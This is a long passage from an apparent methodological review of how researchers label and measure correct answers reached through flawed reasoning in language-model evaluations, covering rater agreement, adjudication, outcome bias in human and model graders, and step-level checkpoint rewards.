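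### Exploration, omissions and harmless errors

In the discussion after the pilot, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and gives it up. Yeadon and colleagues decided not to count exploration itself as an error, but to count any false claim made during it. For example, a model that applies conservation of energy correctly, finds that it doesn't help and moves on has made no error. If it applies the law incorrectly, that step counts as false even if the model never uses the result.

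An omitted proof is not an error either. A plausible claim without support counts as an error only if it is false, and the same goes for an irrelevant statement. A false statement still counts after the model has corrected it. In one example from the instructions, a body falls from height *R*, but step 2 of the solution says 2*R*. The correct label is step 2, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final number.

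These rules would treat the Oxford replies differently. The brief explanation that `sum_even` adds 2 and 4 to get 6 would pass, because everything in it is true. SemCoder's reply describes the run correctly but would fail because its opening sentence misdescribes the function's general purpose. Llama's and GraniteCode's second attempts would fail too. Five of the seven replies that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print would then count as flawed, whereas their raters rejected two.

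### Physicists, models and one adjudicator

In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, as many as the budget allowed. They returned 204 complete labels for 198 solutions, including some from questions that the researchers later dropped. Hardly any solution had a second human reader, so the main study can't show how far physicists agree with each other.

Language models supplied the other set of labels. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled every solution, GPT-5.5 argued against its verdicts, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also produced its own labels without seeing Claude's. Claude then read everything and gave a final verdict. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions, which is a weakness because a model may miss mistakes that it tends to make.

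The physicists and the models agreed on 95.6% of final answers. They also agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3% of the solutions both had labelled; in the remaining solutions, about 36, only one side found an error. When both named a false step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% if they had picked steps at random.

The lead author settled the conflicts without seeing whether a label came from the physicists or the models, which guards against bias towards his colleagues or the models. He also consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 during this phase. Both are newer versions of the models that had taken part in the debate, so they may have favoured the models' labels even with the sources hidden.

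His decisions set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions. They were unevenly spread:

| Final label | Solutions | Label set by the lead author |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer with a false step | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| All others | 213 | 26 (12%) |

The lucky correct answers matter most here, and a single adjudicator decided two thirds of them. They make up 15.6% of the 154 correct answers. If the adjudicator had decided all of those cases the other way, the share would be 5.2%. That is an extreme case, because some of the raters' conflicts may have been only about which step was false.

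How serious the errors were matters even more for this figure. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by the role the error played:

- eight were in an abandoned line of reasoning, or the model repaired them;
- seven were in side remarks that the question didn't ask for;
- seven were mistakes in calculation or algebra that left the answer unchanged;
- two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of the calculation mistakes, a model wrote the same wrong factor of 1 or −1 in two places, and the two cancelled. One of the two serious errors was on a question about whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency also falls. In the other serious error, a model had to count the values below 14 in a spectrum and wrongly assumed that two of them were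 identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so the count was still right.

If only those two solutions counted as lucky, the share would be 1.3% instead of 15.6%. The definition of lucky therefore changes the result more than any plausible amount of rater error would. Lee and colleagues also found that most false steps in long written reasoning play no part in deriving the final answer, although a model made those judgements. The Oxford figures may also mix false steps that affect the answer with ones that don't, and nobody has separated the two.

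### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, however carelessly they read. Kappa corrects for this. Let *o* be the share of items on which two raters agree, and *e* the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same rate of flagging but flagged at random. Then

κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. If the two raters flag shares *a* and *b* of the items, the agreement expected by chance is *e* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The first term is the probability that both flag an item, and the second is the probability that both pass it.

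Yeadon and colleagues give only raw agreement, but a reader can estimate kappa. The final labels put an error in 107 of the 237 solutions, or 45%. If the physicists and the models each flagged that share, the agreement expected by chance, *e*, is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. The observed agreement of 0.793 then gives a kappa of 0.288/0.495, or 0.58. The same formula gives a kappa of 0.43 for the exact step, where observed agreement was 0.514 and expected agreement was 0.151. Zhang and colleagues' experts reached a kappa of 0.82 on failing code, where the error messages could guide them.

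Kappa becomes hard to interpret when one label is very rare, as flawed reasoning was for the strongest models in the Oxford study. Gemini 3 got all 479 outputs right, and the final labels mark one explanation as flawed. Suppose two raters had each flagged one response, but not the same one. They would agree on 477 of 479 responses, or 99.58%. Chance agreement would be (478/479)² + (1/479)², which also rounds to 99.58%. The exact kappa would be −1/478, or about −0.002.

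The next table shows how far kappa can vary while the raters disagree on just two responses.

| Flags per rater | Flags in common | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.6% | −0.002 |
| 2 | 1 | 99.6% | 0.50 |
| 240 | 239 | 99.6% | 0.99 |

A similar result appears in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts. Two sets of ratings for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the ratings were the same. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares kappa with alternatives, such as an index called AC1, that stay close to raw agreement in these cases. These alternatives avoid an alarming score of zero, but they would also hide the fact that the two raters of Gemini 3 never agreed on a flaw. Publishing the counts is more informative: 477 joint passes, no joint flags and two conflicts.

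In the Oxford study, kappa would be useful for Llama 3.2 or Mistral, where about half of the explanations were rejected in the final labels, but nearly useless for Gemini 3. A single kappa for all nine models could also mislead. If two raters both rejected more explanations from the weaker models, they would agree more often than chance predicts across the whole set, even if they agreed only by chance within each model.

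### What three votes can correct

Agreement also gives a rough idea of how accurate the raters are. If two raters are each right with probability *a* and make unrelated mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this to the pilot's 0.859 gives *a* = 0.92. So 90% is a reasonable round figure for how often a trained rater is right about whether a solution contains an error.

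By the same arithmetic as for the Oxford labels, the majority of three such raters is right 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the error of a majority vote falls exponentially as raters are added.

These calculations assume that the raters' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that 5% of the explanations contain something that misleads everyone, such as a false reason beside correct running totals. If each rater is still right 90% of the time overall, each is right on 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, of the remaining explanations. A majority of three is then right 94.2% of the time overall, and adding raters can't raise that above 95%. This problem doesn't show up in agreement figures, because three raters who miss the same error agree perfectly. For the same reason, the pilot's estimate of 92% is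 too high if the physicists shared any mistakes.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* also reports that when models labeled harmful posts about elections, a vote among five models matched the human labels slightly less well than a vote among three. The models may have shared their mistakes, or the two extra ones may have been worse.

### Voting, discussion and a single adjudicator

Studies of medical images have tested ways of settling disagreements between raters more directly than studies of code have. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) describe three ways in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*: take the majority of independent labels, let a senior person decide, or have the raters discuss each disagreement until they agree. They compared voting with discussion on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for diabetic damage.

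Three retina specialists first graded the images alone, then discussed the ones on which they disagreed. Measured against the grades they settled on after discussion, each specialist had found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases of at least moderate disease when working alone. Their majority vote found 88.1%, and they found the other 11.9% only through discussion. The vote's result is close to the 87.6% expected if three raters each find 78% of the cases and their misses are unrelated. If all three specialists missed a sign of disease in the same way, they did not discuss the image, and the comparison counts their grades as correct.

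The discussions also revealed that the specialists had been applying different rules. Some had looked for swelling near the centre of the retina in a wider zone than others. Voting cannot reveal such a difference, because it looks like ordinary disagreement. The Oxford raters could also have applied different rules when judging whether a very short explanation is sound.

Raters who discuss their disagreements tend to find more problems than they dismiss. Krause and colleagues found that discussion raised the severity of a grade more often than it lowered it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts looked for contradictions in texts and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction", apparently because one expert had overlooked something. If the Oxford team settled its disagreements by vote, it may therefore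 have found smaller shares of lucky answers than it would have through discussion.

A vote among three raters choosing between two labels always produces a majority. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* skipped adjudication for that reason when it reduced its grades to two categories. The three graders split on 81 of 669 eyes. Counted by patient, they split on 26, and an automatic screening device agreed with the majority on 12 of those and with the lone dissenter on 14. The device makes mistakes too, but this is little support for assuming that a two-to-one majority is correct.

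A vote on the first false step can fail to produce a winner, because there are many possible labels. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first error in solutions to maths problems. They began with three raters and added up to two more until three agreed. If three never agreed, they discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of them. On the hardest set of problems, the first three raters all agreed on 80.1% of the solutions that ended up labelled sound, but on 47.8% of those labelled flawed.

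The share of correct answers that contained a false step ranged from 3.5% on school maths to 51.8% on the hardest set. Raters struggled most with flawed solutions, so discarding the ones they disagreed on probably removed more flawed solutions than sound ones. The true shares may therefore be higher.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, used discussion for the same task in other subjects. Raters who disagreed saw each other's reasons, could reply to them, and could then change their labels one last time. In physics, all three raters agreed on 87.2% of the solutions in the final set. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.434 in Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, because it describes labels after two rounds of discussion. The researchers had also already discarded about 15% of all solutions, mostly because the raters reached no majority or a wrong answer had no identified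 error. Measuring how reliably people apply a rule requires labels from before the discussion.

When there are two possible labels, an adjudicator who settles conflicts between two raters has the same effect as a third vote. If all three people are 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the two raters are both right 81% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. The final label is then right with probability 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972, the same as with a majority vote of three, but the adjudicator has to read only 18% of the items. A more accurate adjudicator improves the result, but the final label on a contested item is only as reliable as that one person. In the physics study, the contested items include 16 of the 24 lucky answers.

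A statistical alternative is the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of labels and gives more weight to the better raters. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) describes the method and notes that a simple majority vote is often hard to outperform.

Readers can judge any of these methods only if researchers report which one they used. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 labelling tasks in language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers often omitted agreement values and the adjudication method, especially when the labels were used to evaluate a model. Only 34.1% of the tasks came with published guidelines. The gaps in the Oxford paper are therefore common in the field.

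### Correcting a rate for rater error

If researchers know how often their raters go wrong, they can correct the share of flawed explanations without knowing which labels are mistaken. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of flawed explanations that the raters flag, and specificity (*Sp*) is the share of sound ones that they pass. If *t* is the true share of flawed explanations, the observed share *q* consists of the flaws they catch and their false alarms:

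*q* = *t* × *Se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models, and it works equally well for human graders. The table applies it to four published shares of lucky answers. The error rates are invented, because neither study measured its own.

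| Correct answers from | Observed share | *Se* 80%, *Sp* 100% | *Se* 80%, *Sp* 95% | *Se* 95%, *Sp* 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 55.1% | 68.9% | 66.8% | 53.1% |
| Physics solutions | 15.6% | 19.5% | 14.1% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 10.3% | 12.9% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.2% | 0.3% | below 0 | below 0 |

Llama's share stays above half in every column, so the finding that it often misdescribes programs holds even with a fair amount of rater error. Qwen2.5-Coder's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to 13%. When flaws are rare, false alarms matter most because there are so many sound explanations that raters could wrongly flag.

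A negative result means that the assumed error rates can't be right, or that the sample happened to contain unusually few false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model decided whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews made a similar point. Its specificity was 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share fell below 3.2%. The formula also fails when raters flag nothing, because no correction can recover missed cases from an observed rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which an automatic judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

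*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when *Se* and *Sp* add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The formula assumes the same error rates for every explanation, which is doubtful when comparing models, because a false step in a fluent explanation from GPT-5.2 may be harder to spot than one in a clumsy explanation from CodeGemma.

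To measure the error rates, researchers need explanations whose true labels they already know. A few dozen flawed ones would give a rough estimate of sensitivity, but establishing specificity for the strongest models would take many more sound ones. To be 95% confident that raters reject fewer than 0.2% of sound explanations, researchers would have to give them about 1,500 and see no rejections.

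## What knowing the final answer does to a grader

How often a rater makes mistakes depends partly on what the rater knows before reading. Researchers can hide the name of the model that wrote an explanation, the labels other raters gave it, and whether the final answer is correct. The Oxford raters didn't know the model, and they presumably didn't see each other's labels, since the three labels were independent. But they received only correct predictions, so they weren't blind to whether the answer was correct.

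Hiding the model's name guards against prejudice about the model, and hiding other raters' labels keeps one rater's opinion from influencing the next. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) cites an experiment in which existing comments biased later code reviewers. Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), scores from an earlier evaluation influenced model judges. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that influence in the one combination of model and task where the researchers tried them.

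Hiding whether the answer is correct keeps a rater from forgiving a doubtful step because the result came out right. Correctness is hard to hide with code, since anyone who checks an explanation of `sum_even` will add 2 and 4 and find that 6 is right. Model graders can also work out the answer themselves when they mark maths homework. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examined 100 gradings by reasoning models and classed 38 as cases where the grader solved the problem independently instead of tracing the student's steps. Such a grader can compare its answer with the student's and gloss over the steps, even if nobody has supplied the correct answer.

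### Eight model graders with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues used their 237 labelled physics solutions to measure how information about the answer affects model graders. Eight models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read each solution and reported whether it contained a false step and, if so, which came first. The researchers varied only what they told the graders about the answer.

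| Condition | What the grader saw besides the question and the solution | Balanced accuracy | Exact first false step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Hint | The correct answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | The correct answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Revised | Its own blind verdict, then the certified answer | 0.783 | 41.8% |

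Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a grader that flags every solution scores 0.5, as does one that flags none. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wasn't given the answer, it caught 97.2% of the flawed solutions but also flagged nearly all the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

A simple rule that flags any solution whose answer differs from the certified one would score 0.888 without any check of the steps, so the rise from 0.637 to 0.796 need not mean that the grader got better at checking physics. The rule would catch the 83 solutions with wrong answers and miss the 24 that reached the right answer by luck, for a sensitivity of 83/107, or 77.6%, and a specificity of 100%.

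When Yeadon and colleagues separated the two groups, they found that the certified answer had helped only with solutions that had wrong answers. The share of these flagged rose by 0.299, or about 30 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, which was barely better than chance without the answer, flagged 96.2% of them with it, almost as many as Fable 5 at 98.8%. The share of lucky solutions flagged fell by 0.083, with a 95% interval for the change from −0.196 to +0.030. Because the interval includes zero, the drop isn't firm evidence that the answer did harm.

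The published breakdown by type of error implies that the graders caught about 52% of the lucky solutions without the certified answer and 44% with it. Six of the eight graders caught fewer when they had the answer, and one caught more. The researchers had warned them in the prompt that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step. False alarms on sound solutions fell from 34.5% to 24.3%. The graders had become more willing to pass any solution that ended correctly, which helped with sound solutions but probably hurt with lucky ones. Across the 154 solutions with correct answers, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

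The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 24 lucky solutions. The people and models who made the reference labels also had access to the official answers. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers. If so, some lucky solutions may have been labelled sound.

A grader who learns that an answer is certified correct has good reason to be less suspicious of the reasoning. A false step appears in 45% of all 237 solutions, but in 16% of those with correct answers and 100% of those with wrong ones. However, if researchers later use the grader's label to measure how much the reasoning adds to a correct answer, they count the same evidence twice, because the label already takes the answer into account.

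### The same solution with a different certificate

Solutions with wrong answers differ from lucky ones in more than their answers. Most of the lucky solutions contained harmless errors, which graders might overlook whether or not they knew the final answer. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept each solution word for word and changed only the answer they presented to the grader as known to be correct. Any change in the verdict then had to come from what the grader was told, apart from small random variation. The team left out Kimi K3, one of the eight graders, because its developers don't let users turn down its randomness.

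The first test used 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers. Each grader saw a solution once with the true answer certified as correct and once with the solution's own wrong answer certified. Certifying the wrong answer instead of the true one reduced the share of solutions they flagged by 0.659 (interval 0.602 to 0.711). That share was also 0.389 lower than in the blind condition, where no answer was certified.

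The graders even passed errors they had found themselves. In 177 cases, a grader had named the exact first false step when blind. The same grader passed the solution in 2 of those cases when the true answer was certified and in 98 when the wrong answer was certified. Stronger graders were affected too. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions when blind and 19.2% when the wrong answer was certified.

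The second test used 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. When the researchers certified the wrong answer as correct, the share of solutions flagged rose by 0.580 (interval 0.451 to 0.699). In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the grader placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion. A reader of those verdicts would think the grader had found a mistake in the physics, when the solution's answer had only failed to match the certified one.

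False certificates should be rare in output prediction because an interpreter produces the answer. The Oxford raters were like graders given a true certificate and a correct answer, a condition where the measured change was only −0.083. The larger effects show how far a trusted answer can override what a grader finds in the text. They would matter more in studies where the official answer can be wrong, as it sometimes was for the physics questions.

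A model grader can be misled even when it can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that inspected the same database task and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved. The judge that had also received a false cue from a supposed expert marked the run as a failure and scored it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99. This is a single printed example, but a grader that uses an interpreter to check code could also confirm the facts and then defer to what it had been told.

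*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of model judges, meaning that the judges ignore logical errors and look only at the result. Its example is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same rule would make 3.1 greater than 3.85.

Some evidence points the other way. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a study in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their judgements, and another in which official test results led five of six model reviewers to reject fewer acceptable changes to a program. In both studies the models were apparently judging code. Passing the tests is direct evidence of the quality of code, but weaker evidence of the quality of an explanation.

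### People who know how things turned out

Psychologists call the human version of this problem outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, the physician of a man with heart disease chose an operation that would relieve the man's pain and extend his life but kills 8% of patients. The students knew the risk and were asked to rate only the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

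Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, the students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% and the failed one higher in 9.3%. They gave equal ratings in the rest, partly because some remembered their earlier answers. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

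A death could be evidence that the physician overlooked something, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, where the outcome is no evidence of the quality of the choice. The bias remained, at about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. People also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, who each saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the success and failure versions, depending on who had made the decision. The difference was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, so telling raters to ignore the answer is unlikely to be enough.

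These experiments don't show how a programmer would judge an explanation of `isAcronym`. Whether risking the operation was wise has no definite answer, so people may use the outcome to decide. But the claim that the first letters of "an" and "apple" are "an" is plainly false, and a rater who checks it will probably reject it whatever the output was. Knowing the output is more likely to sway a rater who reads quickly or has to decide whether a vague sentence is good enough.

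In *Grading student problem solutions*, Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004) interviewed 30 physics instructors about two student solutions with the same correct numerical answer. One student had explained the reasoning in detail but made two errors that cancelled out. The other had written a few equations with no explanation. Twelve instructors gave the detailed solution the higher mark, 13 preferred the brief one and five scored them equally.

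The researchers looked more closely at six instructors' reasons for their grades. Five of them deducted points mainly when they had evidence that the student had misunderstood something. The detailed solution contained such evidence and the brief one didn't, so a student could lose marks by explaining more. One instructor gave the detailed solution 9.5 out of 10, describing the cancelling errors as "nothing really serious". He gave the brief one full marks, assuming that the student had reasoned exactly as he would have. The sixth instructor expected students to prove that they understood, and gave the detailed solution 5.5 and the brief one 4.

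The study doesn't isolate the effect of the correct answer, because the instructors didn't grade the same work with a wrong answer. The researchers had also boxed the errors, so the grades show how seriously instructors took the errors, not whether they would have noticed them. Still, experts do fill in missing reasoning when a result is right. If the Oxford raters did this too, they would have passed explanations that left out steps, and perhaps some with small false statements, such as GraniteCode's.

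The size of this effect is unknown for people who rate reasoning about code. The evidence suggests that knowing the final answer was more likely to make the Oxford raters too lenient than too strict, which would make the published shares of lucky answers too low. But any raters who expected flawed reasoning to be common could have been too strict.

### An audit of lucky successes in web tasks

A 2026 audit shows that raters can agree closely even when they know every answer was accepted. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets AI agents store lessons from earlier tasks. A model judge labels each successful attempt as genuine or a fluke, so that the system avoids storing bad lessons. On the web tasks, the judge receives both the reference answer and the official verdict.

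The tasks come from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents work on websites modeled on real ones. Of the 7,937 attempts the official software accepted, the judge flagged 412 (5.2%) as flukes. In one of these, the agent had to find certain projects, and the reference answer was "N/A", meaning there were none. The agent took one action, left its search unfinished and gave an empty reply, which the software accepted.

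Two people then checked 200 accepted attempts, half of which the judge had flagged. They agreed with each other on 195 (kappa 0.95). Song and colleagues dropped the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, then compared the judge's verdicts with the people's on the remaining 194. The people confirmed 86 of the 94 flags and found three flukes among the 100 attempts the judge had passed.

This agreement is much higher than among the physicists, probably because most of the flukes were easy to see. Of the 412 flagged attempts, 345 had no final answer. The next table compares the share of such cases on each website with the audit.

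| Website | Flagged attempts | Share with no final answer | Flags confirmed by both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 99 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Reddit | 26 | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| GitLab | 103 | 97% | 18 of 19 |
| Shop administration | 44 | 73% | 13 of 16 |
| Map | 140 | 63% | 15 of 19 |

The human raters confirmed every flag on the two sites where no flagged attempt had an answer, and about 80% on the two sites where a fair number did. Five sites with at most 20 flags each can't establish a precise relationship, but their confirmation rates fall in the expected order. A missing answer is obvious even to a rater who knows that the software accepted the attempt. An error such as "The loop adds every second item" is much harder to catch when the totals and the final answer are correct.

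Song and colleagues do not report what the two people saw. Every attempt in the audit had been accepted, and the people could have known this from the design. If they also saw the judge's label or its stated reason, their agreement with the judge and with each other could partly come from having read the judge's opinion.

The audit is also weaker evidence about missed flukes than its totals suggest, because half of its cases were flagged, compared with 5.2% of all accepted attempts. It found three missed flukes, one among 20 unflagged attempts on GitLab and two among 20 on Map. At those rates, the 2,859 unflagged attempts on the two sites would contain about 186 flukes, while about 370 of the 412 flags would be right. The judge would have found only about two thirds of all flukes. Three cases are far too few to rely on this figure, but the 86 confirmed flags don't rule it out.

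### Keeping the answer out of the label

The simplest change to the Oxford procedure would be to mix in wrong predictions. The nine models left about 1,900 programs unsolved after their last attempt. Shuffling a few hundred explanations from those failed attempts in with the explanations of correct predictions would stop raters from assuming that the answer was right, and would show how often they miss errors. In the Canadian study of failed predictions, about 92% of the classified failures had flawed reasoning, so a rater who passed many explanations of wrong predictions would be missing flaws. Those flaws may be easier to find than the ones behind lucky answers, however, because they made the predictions wrong.

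Hiding the final line, which gives the prediction, has limited use because most explanations in the printed examples already state the output, and an expert can work it out from the others. The line may also be part of the evidence. For example, a rater who saw only CodeGemma's explanation of `isAcronym` would miss that it contradicts the prediction. Researchers could hide the prediction, ask the rater which output the explanation leads to, and then use software to compare that output with the prediction.

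Yeadon and colleagues also tried a stronger form of hiding, showing graders one step at a time without the steps that followed. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and graders found the exact first false step in 19.6% of flawed solutions, down from 26.1%. But this condition also changed the scoring, because a flag on any step counted against the whole solution. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of sound steps, a sound 12-step solution has a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of a false alarm.

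A third option is to have raters commit to a label before they learn the answer. The model graders that did this found the exact false step most often, at 41.8%. Compared with a control that only invited them to reconsider, learning the answer made them withdraw an additional 41% of their false alarms on sound solutions, but also an additional 19% of their correct flags on lucky ones. Researchers should therefore keep both labels and calculate the share of lucky answers from the first one.

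This seems the best of the three for code, since it takes the rater a few extra seconds and lets researchers see every change of mind. Raters can still work out the output themselves, but they have to follow the program to do so. It would also help to measure the missing effect more cleanly, by giving the same explanations to two groups of raters and telling only one group that the interpreter had confirmed the answer. By a standard rule of thumb, just under 600 labels per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of eight percentage points in flagging. For comparison, the Oxford study collected about 7,150 labels.

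## Checking stated values with an interpreter

A person grading an explanation may excuse a false step because the final answer is correct. Software avoids this bias by comparing the stated values with the true values from the code's execution trace. But it can only check values that the model has written out, so researchers have had to find ways to get models to include them in their output.

### Print statements as checkpoints

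*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses print statements as checkpoints. GPT-4o adds them to each program after important assignments, after each loop, and just before the function returns. Each one prints a variable's name and value in a fixed form. GPT-4o may split a dense line into several but may not change what the program does. An interpreter runs the modified program and records the printed values. The model then receives the modified program without the recorded values. For each print statement, it writes some reasoning and then predicts the value, and at the end it predicts the function's output. Software compares each predicted value with the recorded one.

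With checkpoints, the function `isAcronym` could look like this:

```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    joined = "".join([w[0] for w in words])
    print(f'joined: {joined}')
    res = s == joined
    print(f'return_val: {res}')
    return res
```

For the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", the interpreter prints "aa" and then False. GraniteCode's explanation gave the joined letters as "an". A reply in the checkpoint format with the same mistake would get these marks:

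| Item | Interpreter | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `joined` | aa | an | 0 of 0.5 |
| `return_val` | False | False | 0.5 of 0.5 |
| Output | False | False | 1 of 1 |

The comparison catches an error that the Oxford raters let through. It would also catch Llama's missing parking point if a checkpoint printed the set of points after the loop.

Wang and colleagues use these marks to train a model. The checkpoints share one point equally and a correct output earns another, so the reply above gets 1.5 out of 2. In their example, a reply gets the last three of six checkpoints wrong but still gives the right output, and it earns 1.48. This scoring gives a correct answer based on flawed reasoning about three quarters of the full reward, although they write that rewarding each step effectively eliminates such answers.

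The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, samples five replies to each program. At every checkpoint, it takes each reply's mark (1 for a right value, 0 for a wrong one), subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three of the five replies get `joined` right, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so a right value scores +0.82 and a wrong one −1.22. A right value also earns a bonus of 0.3 × (1 + the share of later checkpoints that are right). In `isAcronym`, the bonus for `joined` is 0.6 if `return_val` is also right and 0.3 if it isn't. Training makes high-scoring steps more likely in future replies. A separate score for the output applies to the whole reply, so a correct output also reinforces any earlier false values.

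*Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The model divides the program into blocks and states the variables' values after each one. The first block with a mismatch and all later blocks earn nothing, and the output earns nothing unless every block matches. The reply in Wang and colleagues' example would get 1 point out of 4 if its six checkpoints were equally weighted blocks. A reply that got `joined` wrong in the first block would get nothing.

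### Two averages and a missing count

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of accuracy on CRUXEval. One of their comparison models comes from *CodeReasoner* (2025), which introduced a two-phase training process for small models. The process includes reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the final answer.

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Checkpoint values right (%) | Outputs right (%) |
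|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 51.2 | 75.2 |
| CODEI/O | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| CodeReasoner | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Trained on checkpoint examples, then rewarded for outputs only | 66.3 | 84.5 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7 | 91.6 |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison for StepCodeReasoner because the model in that row was also trained on the format. The other three presumably weren't, so some of their errors may come from the unfamiliar task. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the fourth model's outputs, with 84.5% here and 88.0% in its comparison of training methods.

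CodeReasoner's 63.5% is a share of checkpoints and its 85.6% is a share of programs, so the difference of about 22 points is not the share of its answers that were lucky. The share of lucky correct answers depends on how the false values are distributed among the programs. Suppose a model predicts the outputs of ten programs and gets nine right. It also states four values per program, and 24 of the 40 are right.

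| Where the 16 false values are | Correct outputs with a false value |
|---|---|
| All four values in the failed program and in three others | 3 of 9 |
| Four in the failed program, the rest spread over all nine others | 9 of 9 |

Both cases produce the same two averages, 60% and 90%. When every program has the same number of checkpoints, the gap between the averages sets a minimum for the share of programs with a correct output but a false value, here three in ten. That minimum doesn't hold for CRUXEval, whose programs have between one and seven checkpoints, with a mean of 3.2. CodeReasoner's error rate comes to about 1.17 false values per program. If these were concentrated in programs with seven checkpoints, about 17% of programs would contain one. Programs with wrong outputs, 14.4% of the total, could account for most of those, so as few as 3% of CodeReasoner's correct outputs might come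 with a false value. If the false values were spread thinly, all of its correct outputs might. The same reasoning gives StepCodeReasoner a range from below 1% to about 67%. The ranges overlap so much that the averages don't prove that StepCodeReasoner had fewer lucky answers.

Researchers could settle this by recording, for each program, whether the output was right and whether every checkpoint was right, then publishing how many programs fell into each of the four combinations. Wang and colleagues could do this with the replies they already have, because each reply contains both the checkpoint values and the output.

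*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a software check of the written steps in solutions to school mathematics problems. In three sets of results, 0.5%, 7.5% and 31.6% of the correct answers came with steps that failed the check. The most common fault was a step that used the wrong inputs.

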